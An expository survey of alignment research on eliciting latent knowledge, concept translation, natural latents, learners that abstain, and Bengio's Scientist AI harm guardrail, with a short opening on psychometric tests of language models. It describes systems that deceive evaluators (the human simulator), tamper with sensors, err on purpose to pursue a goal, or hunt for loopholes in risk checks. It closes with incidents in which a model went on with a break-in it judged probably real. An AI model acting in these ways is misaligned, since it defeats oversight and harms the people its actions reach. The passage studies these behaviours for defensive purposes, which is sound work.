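Researchers have applied these tests to language models that fill in human questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a 2023 study in which Dorner and colleagues gave three models a standard personality test. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale, and their answers did not group into the five traits found in humans. The usual measure of consistency between items was sometimes high even so, which falsely suggested that the test worked.

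*GYROval* (2026) describes a larger study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. In humans, average answers to ordinary and reversed items correlated at −0.69 to −0.82, as expected if people who agree with one kind disagree with the other. In the models, they correlated at +0.61 to +0.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in humans. A model's "extraversion" score may therefore mostly measure its tendency to agree.

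Other tests compare groups of respondents that a language model simulates. In *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025), the comparative fit index, for which 1 is the best value, was 0.954 for simulated men and women when only the structure had to match. It fell to 0.953 when the loadings were forced to be equal, and to 0.932 when the intercepts were. A common rule, which *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025) also uses, allows a change of at most 0.01 at each step. Equal loadings meet this rule but equal intercepts don't, so a difference between the simulated men's and women's average scores would be hard to interpret.

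Researchers disagree about how much such failures matter. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) calls this use of the tests "trivial and irrelevant", partly because human groups often fail them too. Those human failures are a good reason not to treat a pass as proof that a model has a human-like personality, but they don't make scores from a failed test comparable. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) still asks for equal intercepts, or an equivalent for ordered answers, before groups are compared directly.

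A pass can also be misleading, because some biases look like the last column of the table. A respondent who wants to appear outgoing will agree more with "I am outgoing" and less with "I am quiet". If these shifts are proportional to the loadings, all the items will support the same false conclusion. The 2026 study of 25 models cites evidence from Salecha and colleagues that language models shift their answers towards the socially desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift grew as the models answered more items, so comparing short and long questionnaires could reveal a bias that might not be visible in one questionnaire alone.

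## Translating between two explicit models of the same world

A neuro-symbolic system can attach the wrong meaning to a named concept because a neural network has to learn that concept from raw input. The strongest theoretical case that replacing the network with explicit variables would not solve this problem comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They suppose that an AI system and its users both reason with explicit Bayesian networks, and they still find no reliable way to train the system to answer questions in human terms.

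### A diamond, a camera and two reporters

Christiano and colleagues wrote the report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond by operating a vault's machinery. A predictor takes a camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The system carries out the actions whose forecast video people would rate most highly. But the best-looking video may come from actions that replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera.

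If the predictor forecasts that video correctly, its network must represent the tampering somewhere. To extract this information, the developers add a "reporter", an extra output that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train the reporter on scenes simple enough that people can be sure of the answer.

The human and AI networks may have different variables. The human network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The AI's might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A reporter that works as intended finds the diamond among those points and converts its position into one of the values of the human network's location variable. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator. The alternative, the human simulator, takes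 only the video and the actions from the AI's network and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No |
| A robber leaves an obvious plastic copy | No | No |
| A robber leaves a copy that looks perfect on camera | No | Yes |

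Scenes like the first three can appear in training, and both reporters answer them correctly. The reporters disagree about the perfect copy, as the colour and shape rules did about the blue cube. But labelling the perfect copy would not help, because the people who supply the labels would call it a diamond and so favour the human simulator.

### Looking for a difference that training can use

Christiano and colleagues consider many ways of favouring the direct translator and look for a counterexample to each. One way is to have a person operate the vault, plan a theft that other people would miss, and label the scene correctly. This would penalise a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that reasons as well as human concepts allow. If people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software, such a reporter could check for all of them. It would still miss an attack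 that relies on a physical effect the human network doesn't include.

If people instead adopt whichever network predicts the videos best, that network may have no variable for "diamond", and they would then be able to label only the video itself.

Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. This favours the direct translator only if it is simpler than the human simulator. The translator needs only the definitions of a few concepts, while the simulator needs the whole human network, but the translation gets longer as the AI's network grows. If the human simulator takes a million numbers to describe, the translation must take fewer than a million for the penalty to favour it.

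Penalising computation is more promising, because the translator can reuse inferences that the predictor has already made. Christiano and colleagues could neither show nor rule out that this advantage would always be large enough. The Alignment Research Center later offered prizes for new ideas, and its *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the possibilities a person would consider.

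*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general result. If the feedback is always correct in training but would be wrong in some later situation, a training method that accepts any agent that behaves optimally in training may produce one that predicts the evaluator's judgement instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that performs optimally will predict the evaluator's judgement.

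"Impossibility" here means that success isn't guaranteed, and the theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone. A method that also examines the agent's variables could still work.

The proof also assumes that the agent and the developers share the same variables, so the human simulator is a problem even when no translation is needed. The problem is worse when their variables differ. Friedl and colleagues define an honest answer as the value the agent considers most probable, but they note that this definition may not apply to a question about something that has no counterpart in the agent's model.

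### The furred red cube

Armstrong's formal account of model splintering describes what can happen to a concept when one model replaces another. A model is written as M = {F, E, Q}, where F is a set of features, such as pressure or colour, E is the set of environments (combinations of feature values) in which the model is meant to apply, and Q gives the probability of some features given others.

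A refinement M* = {F*, E*, Q*} covers every environment that M covers and does at least as well in them by some standard, such as accuracy. A map q takes the richer model to the poorer one, usually by dropping the new features. For example, the ideal gas law treats a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure as the same environment. The van der Waals equation distinguishes them by how much space their molecules take up, and q maps both to "a litre of gas".

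If the old model has a reward R, a reward R* on the new model carries it over when

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every environment e* that q covers.

The reward splinters when there are several natural choices of R* that disagree.

In the full version of Yudkowsky's example, rubes are smooth and stay dark at night, while bleggs are furred and glow. Suppose the old model records only colour and texture, and the reward counts red objects. The new model adds shape and glow. Scoring each of the features "red", "smooth", "cube" and "dark" as 1 or 0 gives many ways to carry the reward over, because any weights that add up to one will work. They can disagree about a furred red cube that doesn't glow:

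| Reward for each object | Ordinary rube | Ordinary blegg | Furred red cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all four features | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The last formula, from Armstrong, penalises redness but still gives the right reward for every ordinary object. The old model's environments include no furred red objects, so q does not cover this one, and the equation does not constrain its reward.

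A single furred red cube among a billion rubes is enough to splinter the reward. One more ordinary rube would also be enough if we allowed rewards such as "count every red object except this one", so Armstrong counts only "natural" rewards, which are roughly the simple ones. He doesn't fix a measure of simplicity. The formalism shows where a choice is needed, but someone still has to supply a prior over the candidates.

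Refining a model in small steps can also hide the ambiguity. Suppose a model records only colour, first for the training objects and then for a mixed pile, and later gains a feature for shape. The natural reward counts red objects at every step. Going straight from the training objects to the final model would show that the reward could equally well count cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends checking each new model against the original training situation.

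### When a Bayesian update changes the concepts

Armstrong argues that even an ideal Bayesian reasoner would not treat such a change of concepts as special. AIXI, a theoretical agent, considers every computer program that could have produced its observations. If the evidence starts to favour quantum physics over classical physics, AIXI moves probability from one group of programs to another, as it does after any observation. We could measure how much the programs disagree about a reward, but only after someone had specified how the reward applies to each program's variables, which is the translation we were looking for.

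With hindsight, we can always describe the change as a Bayesian update over a larger set of features. Armstrong considers this misleading, because the hard part is finding the missing feature and deciding what to do about it. A model whose only feature is colour can't distinguish the furred red cube from other red objects, and we can't write down the "smooth" reward in it. This is the M-open problem, except that the model lacks a feature rather than a law.

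In a comment on Armstrong's proposal, the researcher Koen Holtman objected to treating splintering as another name for being out of distribution. Suppose a classifier learns from black cats and white dogs and then sees a white cat. The picture is out of distribution, but the classifier's features and probabilities have not changed. Holtman sees a refinement as a change a learning system makes to itself. When Armstrong asked why the distinction matters, Holtman replied that the two events call for different precautions. Engineers can monitor the inputs for unfamiliar cases, or they can limit how a system revises its own features.

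Holtman is right about the classifier, but the people watching it have a richer model, with separate features for colour and species. The classifier's rule splinters when we translate it into their model. Comparing two models is therefore still useful when neither of them changes.

Holtman also recommends defining rewards using only features that every refinement will keep, such as sensor readings. This would prevent splintering, but in the vault it would reward the system for what the camera shows.

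### Caring about ghosts

The developers of the vault want the diamond itself to be safe, not just a reassuring picture of it. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* argues more generally that what people value depends mostly on latent variables in their own models of the world. Someone may want strangers to be happy without ever meeting them or finding out whether they are happy. If an AI system learns values by asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds, they will rank worlds with visible mass graves low. The system may then learn to prefer worlds where atrocities go unreported.

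So the system should aim at the variable itself, not at people's estimates of it. But some of these variables may not correspond to anything real. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, a more accurate model will have no variable for it. A system that uses the person's model will make bad predictions, but if it uses a better model, part of what the person values may be undefined.

Abram Demski, from whom Wentworth borrowed the problem's name, replied that the system doesn't need a general method for matching variables. It could plan using the person's values and the beliefs they would endorse on reflection. People have already valued things that turned out not to exist, and the system could learn how they would want it to handle such cases. This is a reasonable answer for ghosts, but the system would have to learn the person's beliefs as well as their values. Wentworth points out that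 a person's behaviour depends only on their estimates, so it leaves even their values badly underdetermined.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) gives the most developed positive answer, identifying variables that can always be translated. In it, two Bayesian observers, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain those predictions with different latent variables, Λ_A and Λ_B. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses.

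Both variables must satisfy mediation, which means that once we know the latent variable, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable also satisfies redundancy, meaning that either X₁ or X₂ alone is enough to determine it. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is close to being one. We can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk tell us almost nothing about a distant one.

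To see why the conditions are sufficient, note that X₁ and X₂ each contain all the information in Alice's variable, so it is information they share. By mediation, Bob's variable accounts for everything they share. In symbols,

H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) = 0,

where the left-hand side is the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains once we know Bob's. The conditions are also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent variable, or X₂. Both choices satisfy mediation, so Alice's variable must be a function of each.

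The theorem applies to rubes. Let X₁ be an object's colour and X₂ its shape. In a pile of red cubes and blue eggs, colour and shape determine each other, so "rube" is an exact natural latent. Alice can define it by colour, Bob can define it by shape, and they can still translate perfectly. Now suppose a new pile also contains blue cubes and red eggs, with the two colours and the two shapes equally common. If one object in a thousand is a blue cube or red egg, Bob's variable leaves 0.01 bits of uncertainty about Alice's. If one in ten is, it leaves 0.47 bits, and if half are, it leaves a full bit. As redundancy fails, the two definitions no longer pick out the same objects. Nobody could predict this from the guarantee for the first pile, but anyone with an explicit model of the new pile can measure it.

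### Nearly natural, nearly agreed

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell prove an approximate version. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, the uncertainty left in Alice's variable is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red.

In their example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, so knowing one majority almost determines the other. The redundancy error is only about 0.058 bits, because the majority is in doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem guarantees that someone who thinks in terms of the coin's bias can work out Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

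The requirement that Alice and Bob make the same predictions tolerates much less error. Wentworth and Lorell's earlier *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample. A channel receives a million random bits and outputs a million. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise, and each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. Yet Alice's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message, while Bob's contains nothing.

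One reply is that Alice and Bob should have different concepts because they expect very different worlds. That seems right, but the example is still worrying. A single transmission could persuade Bob to adopt Alice's view, so a concept that meets both conditions almost perfectly beforehand can be useless after one observation.

Wentworth and Lorell's partial repair is to build a latent variable by resampling each part of the data given the rest. In the channel example, the two observers then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the variable implies about the data. Their general bound gets worse as the number of variables grows. Lorell (2025) reports in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* that Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an earlier proof about resampling to be wrong, and replaces it with one that uses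 a different measure of distance.

### Is a diamond a natural latent?

Many pairs of observables have no useful natural latent. An exact natural latent must be something that can be determined with certainty from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone. If every combination of their values is possible, only a constant meets this requirement, and a constant gives no information about either observable.

The choice of observables matters a great deal in the vault example. Let X₁ be the camera picture and X₂ the reading of a scale under the diamond. If a thief can fool both at once, neither determines whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails for the variable people care about. It can hold for "the sensors report a diamond", which is close to what the human simulator tracks. Two halves of the object on the pedestal would be better observables, since each half is either diamond or glass. But the theorem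 then requires people and the AI system to make the same predictions about the material of each half, even in scenes where people cannot check it.

Wentworth and Lorell expect many human concepts to qualify. They point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so babies must already have likely meanings in mind. They also point out that neural networks seem to contain many concepts people recognise. The evidence from networks is weaker than it looks, because most of them learn from text and pictures that people made.

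Concepts in human values are a harder test. Armstrong uses the example of honour, which has meant reputation, chastity, personal integrity and a duty of revenge. People in a strong honour culture may have felt that these were a single thing. If these features once predicted one another and no longer do, honour has lost its redundancy, as "rube" did in the mixed pile. The theorem can't determine which of these features a person who valued honour should value now.

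### Testing a translation

Explicit models do not remove these ambiguities, but they allow people to test a proposed translation before relying on it. Suppose the AI's network has variables for the object on the pedestal, the camera and the picture. An engineer could write down two candidate translations of "the diamond is in the vault" and compare them with the human network under several interventions:

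| Intervention | Human network | "The object is a diamond" | "The picture shows a diamond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cut the camera's cable | Yes | Yes | No |
| Swap the diamond for a perfect copy | No | No | Yes |

The object-based translation changes when the human network's answer changes, while the picture-based one fails both interventions. The engineer can run these interventions without staging a theft or waiting for one. With a neural network, the engineer would first have to find the variables in its activations.

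*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) uses a similar comparison to search for translations. Let U be a utility function on the states of an old model, and let φ map each state of a new model to a probability distribution over old states. Then φ can be used to apply U to new states. The method translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back. It chooses the φ that brings the translated result closest to the new model's own prediction.

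This test can fail when there is a symmetry, as it did with the swapped bits in XOR. Suppose both models contain two identical rooms, and the only action moves the diamond from one to the other. A translation that exchanges the rooms predicts every move correctly, but it gives the wrong answer to someone who wants the diamond in the left-hand room. The human network also can't provide a reference answer for an intervention it can't represent, such as an attack through an unknown property of transistors.

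Size is a further obstacle. Christiano and colleagues consider a network with ten trillion variables, which a program could query one by one but no person could read. They compare the task to finding ourselves in the source code of a simulation that contains our world. That might take a few years, whereas discovering the simulation's laws from scratch would have taken tens of thousands. They suspect that the right match would be obvious once found, but they have no general procedure for confirming it.

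## Explicit theories as a safety check on AI actions

Even when people can't confirm that they have translated an AI system's variables correctly, they could limit the system to actions that are acceptable under all its plausible hypotheses. Where the hypotheses disagree, the system would ask for help or do nothing. Researchers first developed this approach for learners with a list of hypotheses, and some now want to apply it to AI systems that model the whole world.

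### Learners that can say "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defined a strict version called KWIK learning. For each input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or output "I don't know". If it outputs "I don't know", it then receives the correct answer, possibly with noise. A single wrong answer fails the whole run, and the learner may output "I don't know" only a limited number of times. An adversary may choose the inputs, so the learner can't rely on new inputs resembling old ones.

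If the list of hypotheses is finite and the data has no noise, the learner can keep every hypothesis that fits the data so far and answer only when they all agree. When they disagree, it declines, then uses the correct answer to delete the hypotheses that were wrong. Each refusal deletes at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with N declines at most N − 1 times. With noise-free colour and shape rules, it would label every red cube and blue egg, decline to label the first blue cube, and then have only the correct rule left.

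In another example, one regular at a bar starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. Ten regulars give 90 possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker, so the learner declines to predict at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the outcome for every possible group could decline 1,024 times.

The guarantee fails if the true rule is missing from the list, and the learner can discover this only if it declines an input and the correct answer eliminates every hypothesis. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) notes that storing the list may also take an exponential amount of memory. Avoiding all mistakes can also mean declining many inputs. If a rule requires some unknown subset of 40 features to be present, a learner that may guess needs to make at most 41 mistakes, while a KWIK learner may have to decline about a million times.

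### Asking when the most probable models differ

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) extended the idea to partly random behaviour. The system imitates a person, the demonstrator, and keeps a posterior over models of the person's behaviour. A model counts as plausible if its posterior probability is at least α times the total for all models that are at least as probable. The system takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the system asks the demonstrator to choose.

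Here is the result if the plausible models are the colour and shape rules:

| Object | Lowest probability of "rube" | Lowest probability of "blegg" | Chance of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0% |
| Blue cube | 0.02 | 0.02 | 96% |
| Object in the dark | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

Like mutual information, the chance of asking responds to disagreement and ignores noise.

The true model, which has prior probability w, stays on the plausible list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. While it is there, the system is never more likely than the demonstrator to take a given action on its own. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post about the paper, applies this to a model that predicts well at first and later errs on purpose to pursue a goal. Such a model can trigger a question, but it can't make a harmful action more likely than it would be with the demonstrator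 acting.

In a toy example, the system learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 possible models. Over 32,768 steps it asked about 487 times, or on roughly 4% of the occasions when a client needed a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The proof is far less informative than the experiment, because it limits the expected sum, over all steps, of the cubed probability of asking to about 2 × 10⁵⁰, when that sum can't exceed 32,768 anyway.

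Cohen and colleagues also assume that the true demonstrator is among the models, which they concede is often unrealistic. A related agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) plans for the worst of its plausible models, but it is practical only with very simple sets of models.

### Networks without a list

For neural networks, an ensemble can substitute for a list of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues cite work by Menda and colleagues in which a system became more robust by handing control to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed. But those experiments used settings that restart after a failure. The imitators could also all make the same mistake, as the copies of BERT did.

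Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, suggest training a network to approximate the posterior itself. They cite the GFlowNet that sampled graphs of the T-cell proteins, among other work, as evidence that this is feasible. They also warn that an agent might learn to find loopholes in the network's risk estimates, much as in reward hacking.

Asking a network whether it knows the answer is no substitute for comparing hypotheses. *KnowRL* (Kale and Dhami, 2025) cites research in which even the best language models misjudged their own competence in more than one in five cases.

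### A bound on harm

The main result of Bengio and colleagues concerns actions that another system proposes. They consider a set of theories, one of which is correct, that each estimate the harm an action would cause. The average of these estimates can be too low if most of the theories underestimate the harm, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

To avoid giving every far-fetched theory a veto, they use the same test of plausibility as Cohen and colleagues. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, at every step,

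P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) among the plausible theories.

This result requires the true theory to be on a countable list and α to be smaller than δ times that theory's prior probability, but the data need not be independent. A second result, for independent data, uses the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability. That theory's estimate of the harm probability is eventually at least as high as the true value, but the result doesn't specify how much data this takes.

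Suppose three theories have posteriors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the system may take an action only if the estimated chance of harm is below 10%.

| Action | Harm under each theory | Average | Highest, α = 0.05 | Highest, α = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9%, 9%, 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| B | 0%, 100%, 0% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 0%, 0%, 100% | 1% | 0% | 100% |

The average allows all three actions and doesn't distinguish A from B. With α at 0.05, the third theory is too improbable to count, so the check still allows C.

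Bengio and colleagues tested their bounds on a simulated gambling machine with ten arms, each with ten yes-or-no features. A hidden rule determines which features earn a reward, and the machine explodes if a single reward is too high. The check rarely rejected an action when α was near 1, and explosions were frequent. With α near 0, it rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. At values in between, the check did about as well as one that used the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

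There are 1,024 possible rules, all equally probable at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. The values of α that the proof covers are therefore probably among the overcautious ones. With larger values of α, the estimate was still at least as high as the true risk more often than the proof guarantees, but mostly for safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low.

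The evidence may also fail to distinguish the theory "harm occurred" from the theory "the system recorded harm". The two agree as long as the recording works, and if the recording fails, the data will favour the wrong one. But with a small enough α, both probably stay on the list of plausible theories until the first failure. If tampering with the record counts as harm under the correct theory, the check can block the first attempt to tamper.

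### Scientist AI

LawZero, a research organisation that Bengio founded, is developing a larger design called Scientist AI. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its central part, a neural network called the Predictor. The Predictor's variables are statements that are either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". Given a statement and some context, the Predictor estimates the posterior probability that the statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the estimate for the statement about rain is 0.05.

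In theory, the hypotheses are causal models, written as programs that give every variable an equation. The prior favours shorter programs. Nobody can compute the posterior over all the hypotheses, so training only teaches the network to approximate it.

Before training, a process called contextualisation divides the data into facts and communication acts. Facts are direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a particular source said something at a certain time. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that calls its product safe. The record is evidence that the company made this statement, but the product's safety remains a latent variable.

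Suppose the product has an even chance of being safe, and the company would call it safe with a probability of 0.99 if it was and 0.90 if it wasn't. A model that imitates text would learn to give the company's statement a probability of about 0.95. But hearing the statement raises the probability that the product is safe only from 0.50 to 0.52. If the statement came instead from a laboratory that would call the product safe with a probability of 0.95 if it was and 0.10 if it wasn't, the probability that it is safe would rise to 0.90.

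A component called the Explainer proposes latent statements that could help answer a query. When a record contains a claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among the latent statements. The Predictor must therefore estimate whether claims are true even in fields with few recorded facts. For a hard question, the system can sample several sets of latent statements, use the Predictor to sample whether each statement is true, and average the resulting answers. For a mathematical conjecture, the latent statements might form a sketch of a proof.

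Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the scaffold, decides whether to release an answer. It uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm with and without the release, then calculates

logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold), where logit p = ln[p / (1 − p)].

If the difference reaches a threshold, the guardrail withholds the answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm without the release were 1%, the difference would be about 3.7. The scale measures relative changes, so a threshold of 1 would block an answer that raises the chance of harm from one in a million to one in ten thousand (a difference of 4.6) but allow one that raises it from 30% to 50% (0.85).

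Only part of this system is open to inspection:

| Part | Explicit | In the network's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | The wording of each statement | What the network takes the wording to mean |
| Hypotheses | The latent statements proposed for a query | The rest of the model of the world |
| Probabilities | The number for each statement | How the network arrived at it |
| Safety rule | The definition of harm, the threshold and the scaffold's code | The estimate of harm |

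### What fixes a statement's meaning

A full sentence is a more precise label than "rube", but Bengio and colleagues say that wording alone does not determine what a latent statement means. They expect the evidence to settle its meaning, because the statement has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements and conflicting reports from many sources. A hidden second meaning would usually fit some of these badly and take more information to describe.

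This argument is good against arbitrary misreadings but weaker against a simple alternative that fits the same records, as the colour and shape rules did. "The diamond is in the vault" and "a careful viewer would believe that the diamond is in the vault" can fit the same labelled scenes, as can the two reporters described by Christiano and colleagues. Recording testimony separately helps because it stops a viewer's mistaken report from counting as a fact. But requiring a separate variable for the diamond doesn't guarantee that the network gives it the right meaning.

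Bengio and colleagues assume, but have not proved, that the Predictor will express any remaining ambiguity as uncertainty. They suggest testing whether its answers remain consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. These tests would catch many errors but could miss a symmetrical one, such as swapping 0 and 1 in the XOR task. They also say that they only partly solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The Explainer's statements must contribute to accurate predictions, so an explanation that doesn't should raise the training loss, but the weights could still contain beliefs that no statement expresses.

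The paper also specifies what contextualisation must achieve without giving an algorithm for it. Its examples show that it is hard to decide what counts as a fact. The stated rule allows only measurements, computations and proofs, yet the paper's example of a verified fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun, and LawZero's examples include the claim that smoking increases the risk of lung cancer. Both are true, but someone had to judge that the evidence was strong enough. If that judgement were wrong for another claim, the posterior would be computed as if the claim were certain. Bengio and colleagues suggest data-quality checks and more cautious predictions to deal with such errors.

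### Safe according to the posterior

The safety argument also depends on how the Predictor learns. A football player who forecasts their own team's defeat could make the forecast come true by playing badly on purpose. To avoid a similar incentive, training must never reward the Predictor for what happens after it releases an answer. It can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. Developers may include later events in the data for a new training run, but they must not choose between versions based on the effects of deploying them.

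Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail, deploying it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm above a set limit. Their theorem states that at every point in training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R.

The definitions of R and C group Predictors into narrow bands by training loss. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if we accept that C is finite, but it is hard to show that C and R are small.

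They argue that serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which are rare by chance and which there is no direct reason to expect from training. In one illustration, a chatbot harms 100 users only if the guardrail misjudges 100 messages to each of them. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% probability, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

However, errors in neural networks are often not independent. If 1% of Predictors misunderstood the word "harm" in a way that caused all 10,000 errors, the probability would be 1%. Bengio and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and they argue that a misreading aligned with one particular harm should be rare and should conflict with other evidence. That is plausible, but it depends on whether the evidence fixes the meaning of "harm". They acknowledge that finding many dangerous Predictors in a band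 would show that R is not small, but failing to find them would not prove that it is.

Even a perfect result would depend on the posterior, which the theorem uses to calculate how much harm a Predictor would cause, so a hazard that doesn't show up in the data isn't counted. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the set of causal models includes a correct one. They defend this by allowing programs of any length, which makes the set broader than in any of the other cases. But the Explainer can propose only a few statements at a time, so the M-open problem, in which no candidate is correct, can still arise there.

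Small risks can also accumulate. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects added up, a one-in-a-million risk would become about 2%. The paper therefore requires a separate check on the whole deployment. LawZero's summary states that "SAI training does not produce a schemer", which is a stronger claim than the theorem establishes.

### A minority theory behind an average

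The 2024 bound used the highest estimate of harm among the plausible theories. The Scientist AI guardrail instead uses the Predictor's single probability, which approximates an average over the theories. It would therefore treat actions A and B in the earlier table alike.

A low threshold offers some protection. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% if the system withholds an answer, and that releasing the answer would make harm certain under a theory with a posterior of 1% but change nothing under the others. Releasing it would then raise the average chance of harm to about 1.1%. This increases the log-odds by 2.4, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would block the answer. But if the chance of harm were already 10% with the answer withheld, the same theory would increase the log-odds by only 0.1, and the guardrail would release the answer.

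The Explainer could reveal the disagreement by proposing the theory as a latent statement. The scaffold could then estimate the harm separately with the statement true and false, much as adding a clarification revealed the two readings of an ambiguous request. Sampling a few cases isn't enough, though, because a statement with a probability of 1% has an 82% chance of never coming up true in 20 independent samples. Searching for plausible theories that predict harm would be safer, and the 2024 paper lists how to do this efficiently as an open problem.

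The Predictor can also estimate whether the posterior probability of a statement, which is an average over theories, lies in a given range. This shows how uncertain the network is about the correct average, but not how much the theories disagree.

### From design to working system

The 2026 paper contains no experiments. It cites the GFlowNet for causal graphs as an early implementation of the approach, but that network worked on a far smaller problem. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor from scratch, but they suggest that fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data could give early evidence of whether the approach improves safety and reasoning.

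Lu and Bengio, writing after a series of security incidents in 2026, treat the Predictor as one safeguard among several. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, the Predictor would estimate how likely the patch was to fix the flaw, interrupt a service or create a new weakness. Separate controls would limit the agent's permissions, verify its target and refer doubtful cases to a person.

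In some reported incidents, Anthropic's models were told they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Their commands would be harmless if the target was simulated, but a break-in if it was real. One model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. A guardrail that estimated the harm under each hypothesis could have flagged the difference before either model acted, provided that it considered the hypothesis that the target was real.
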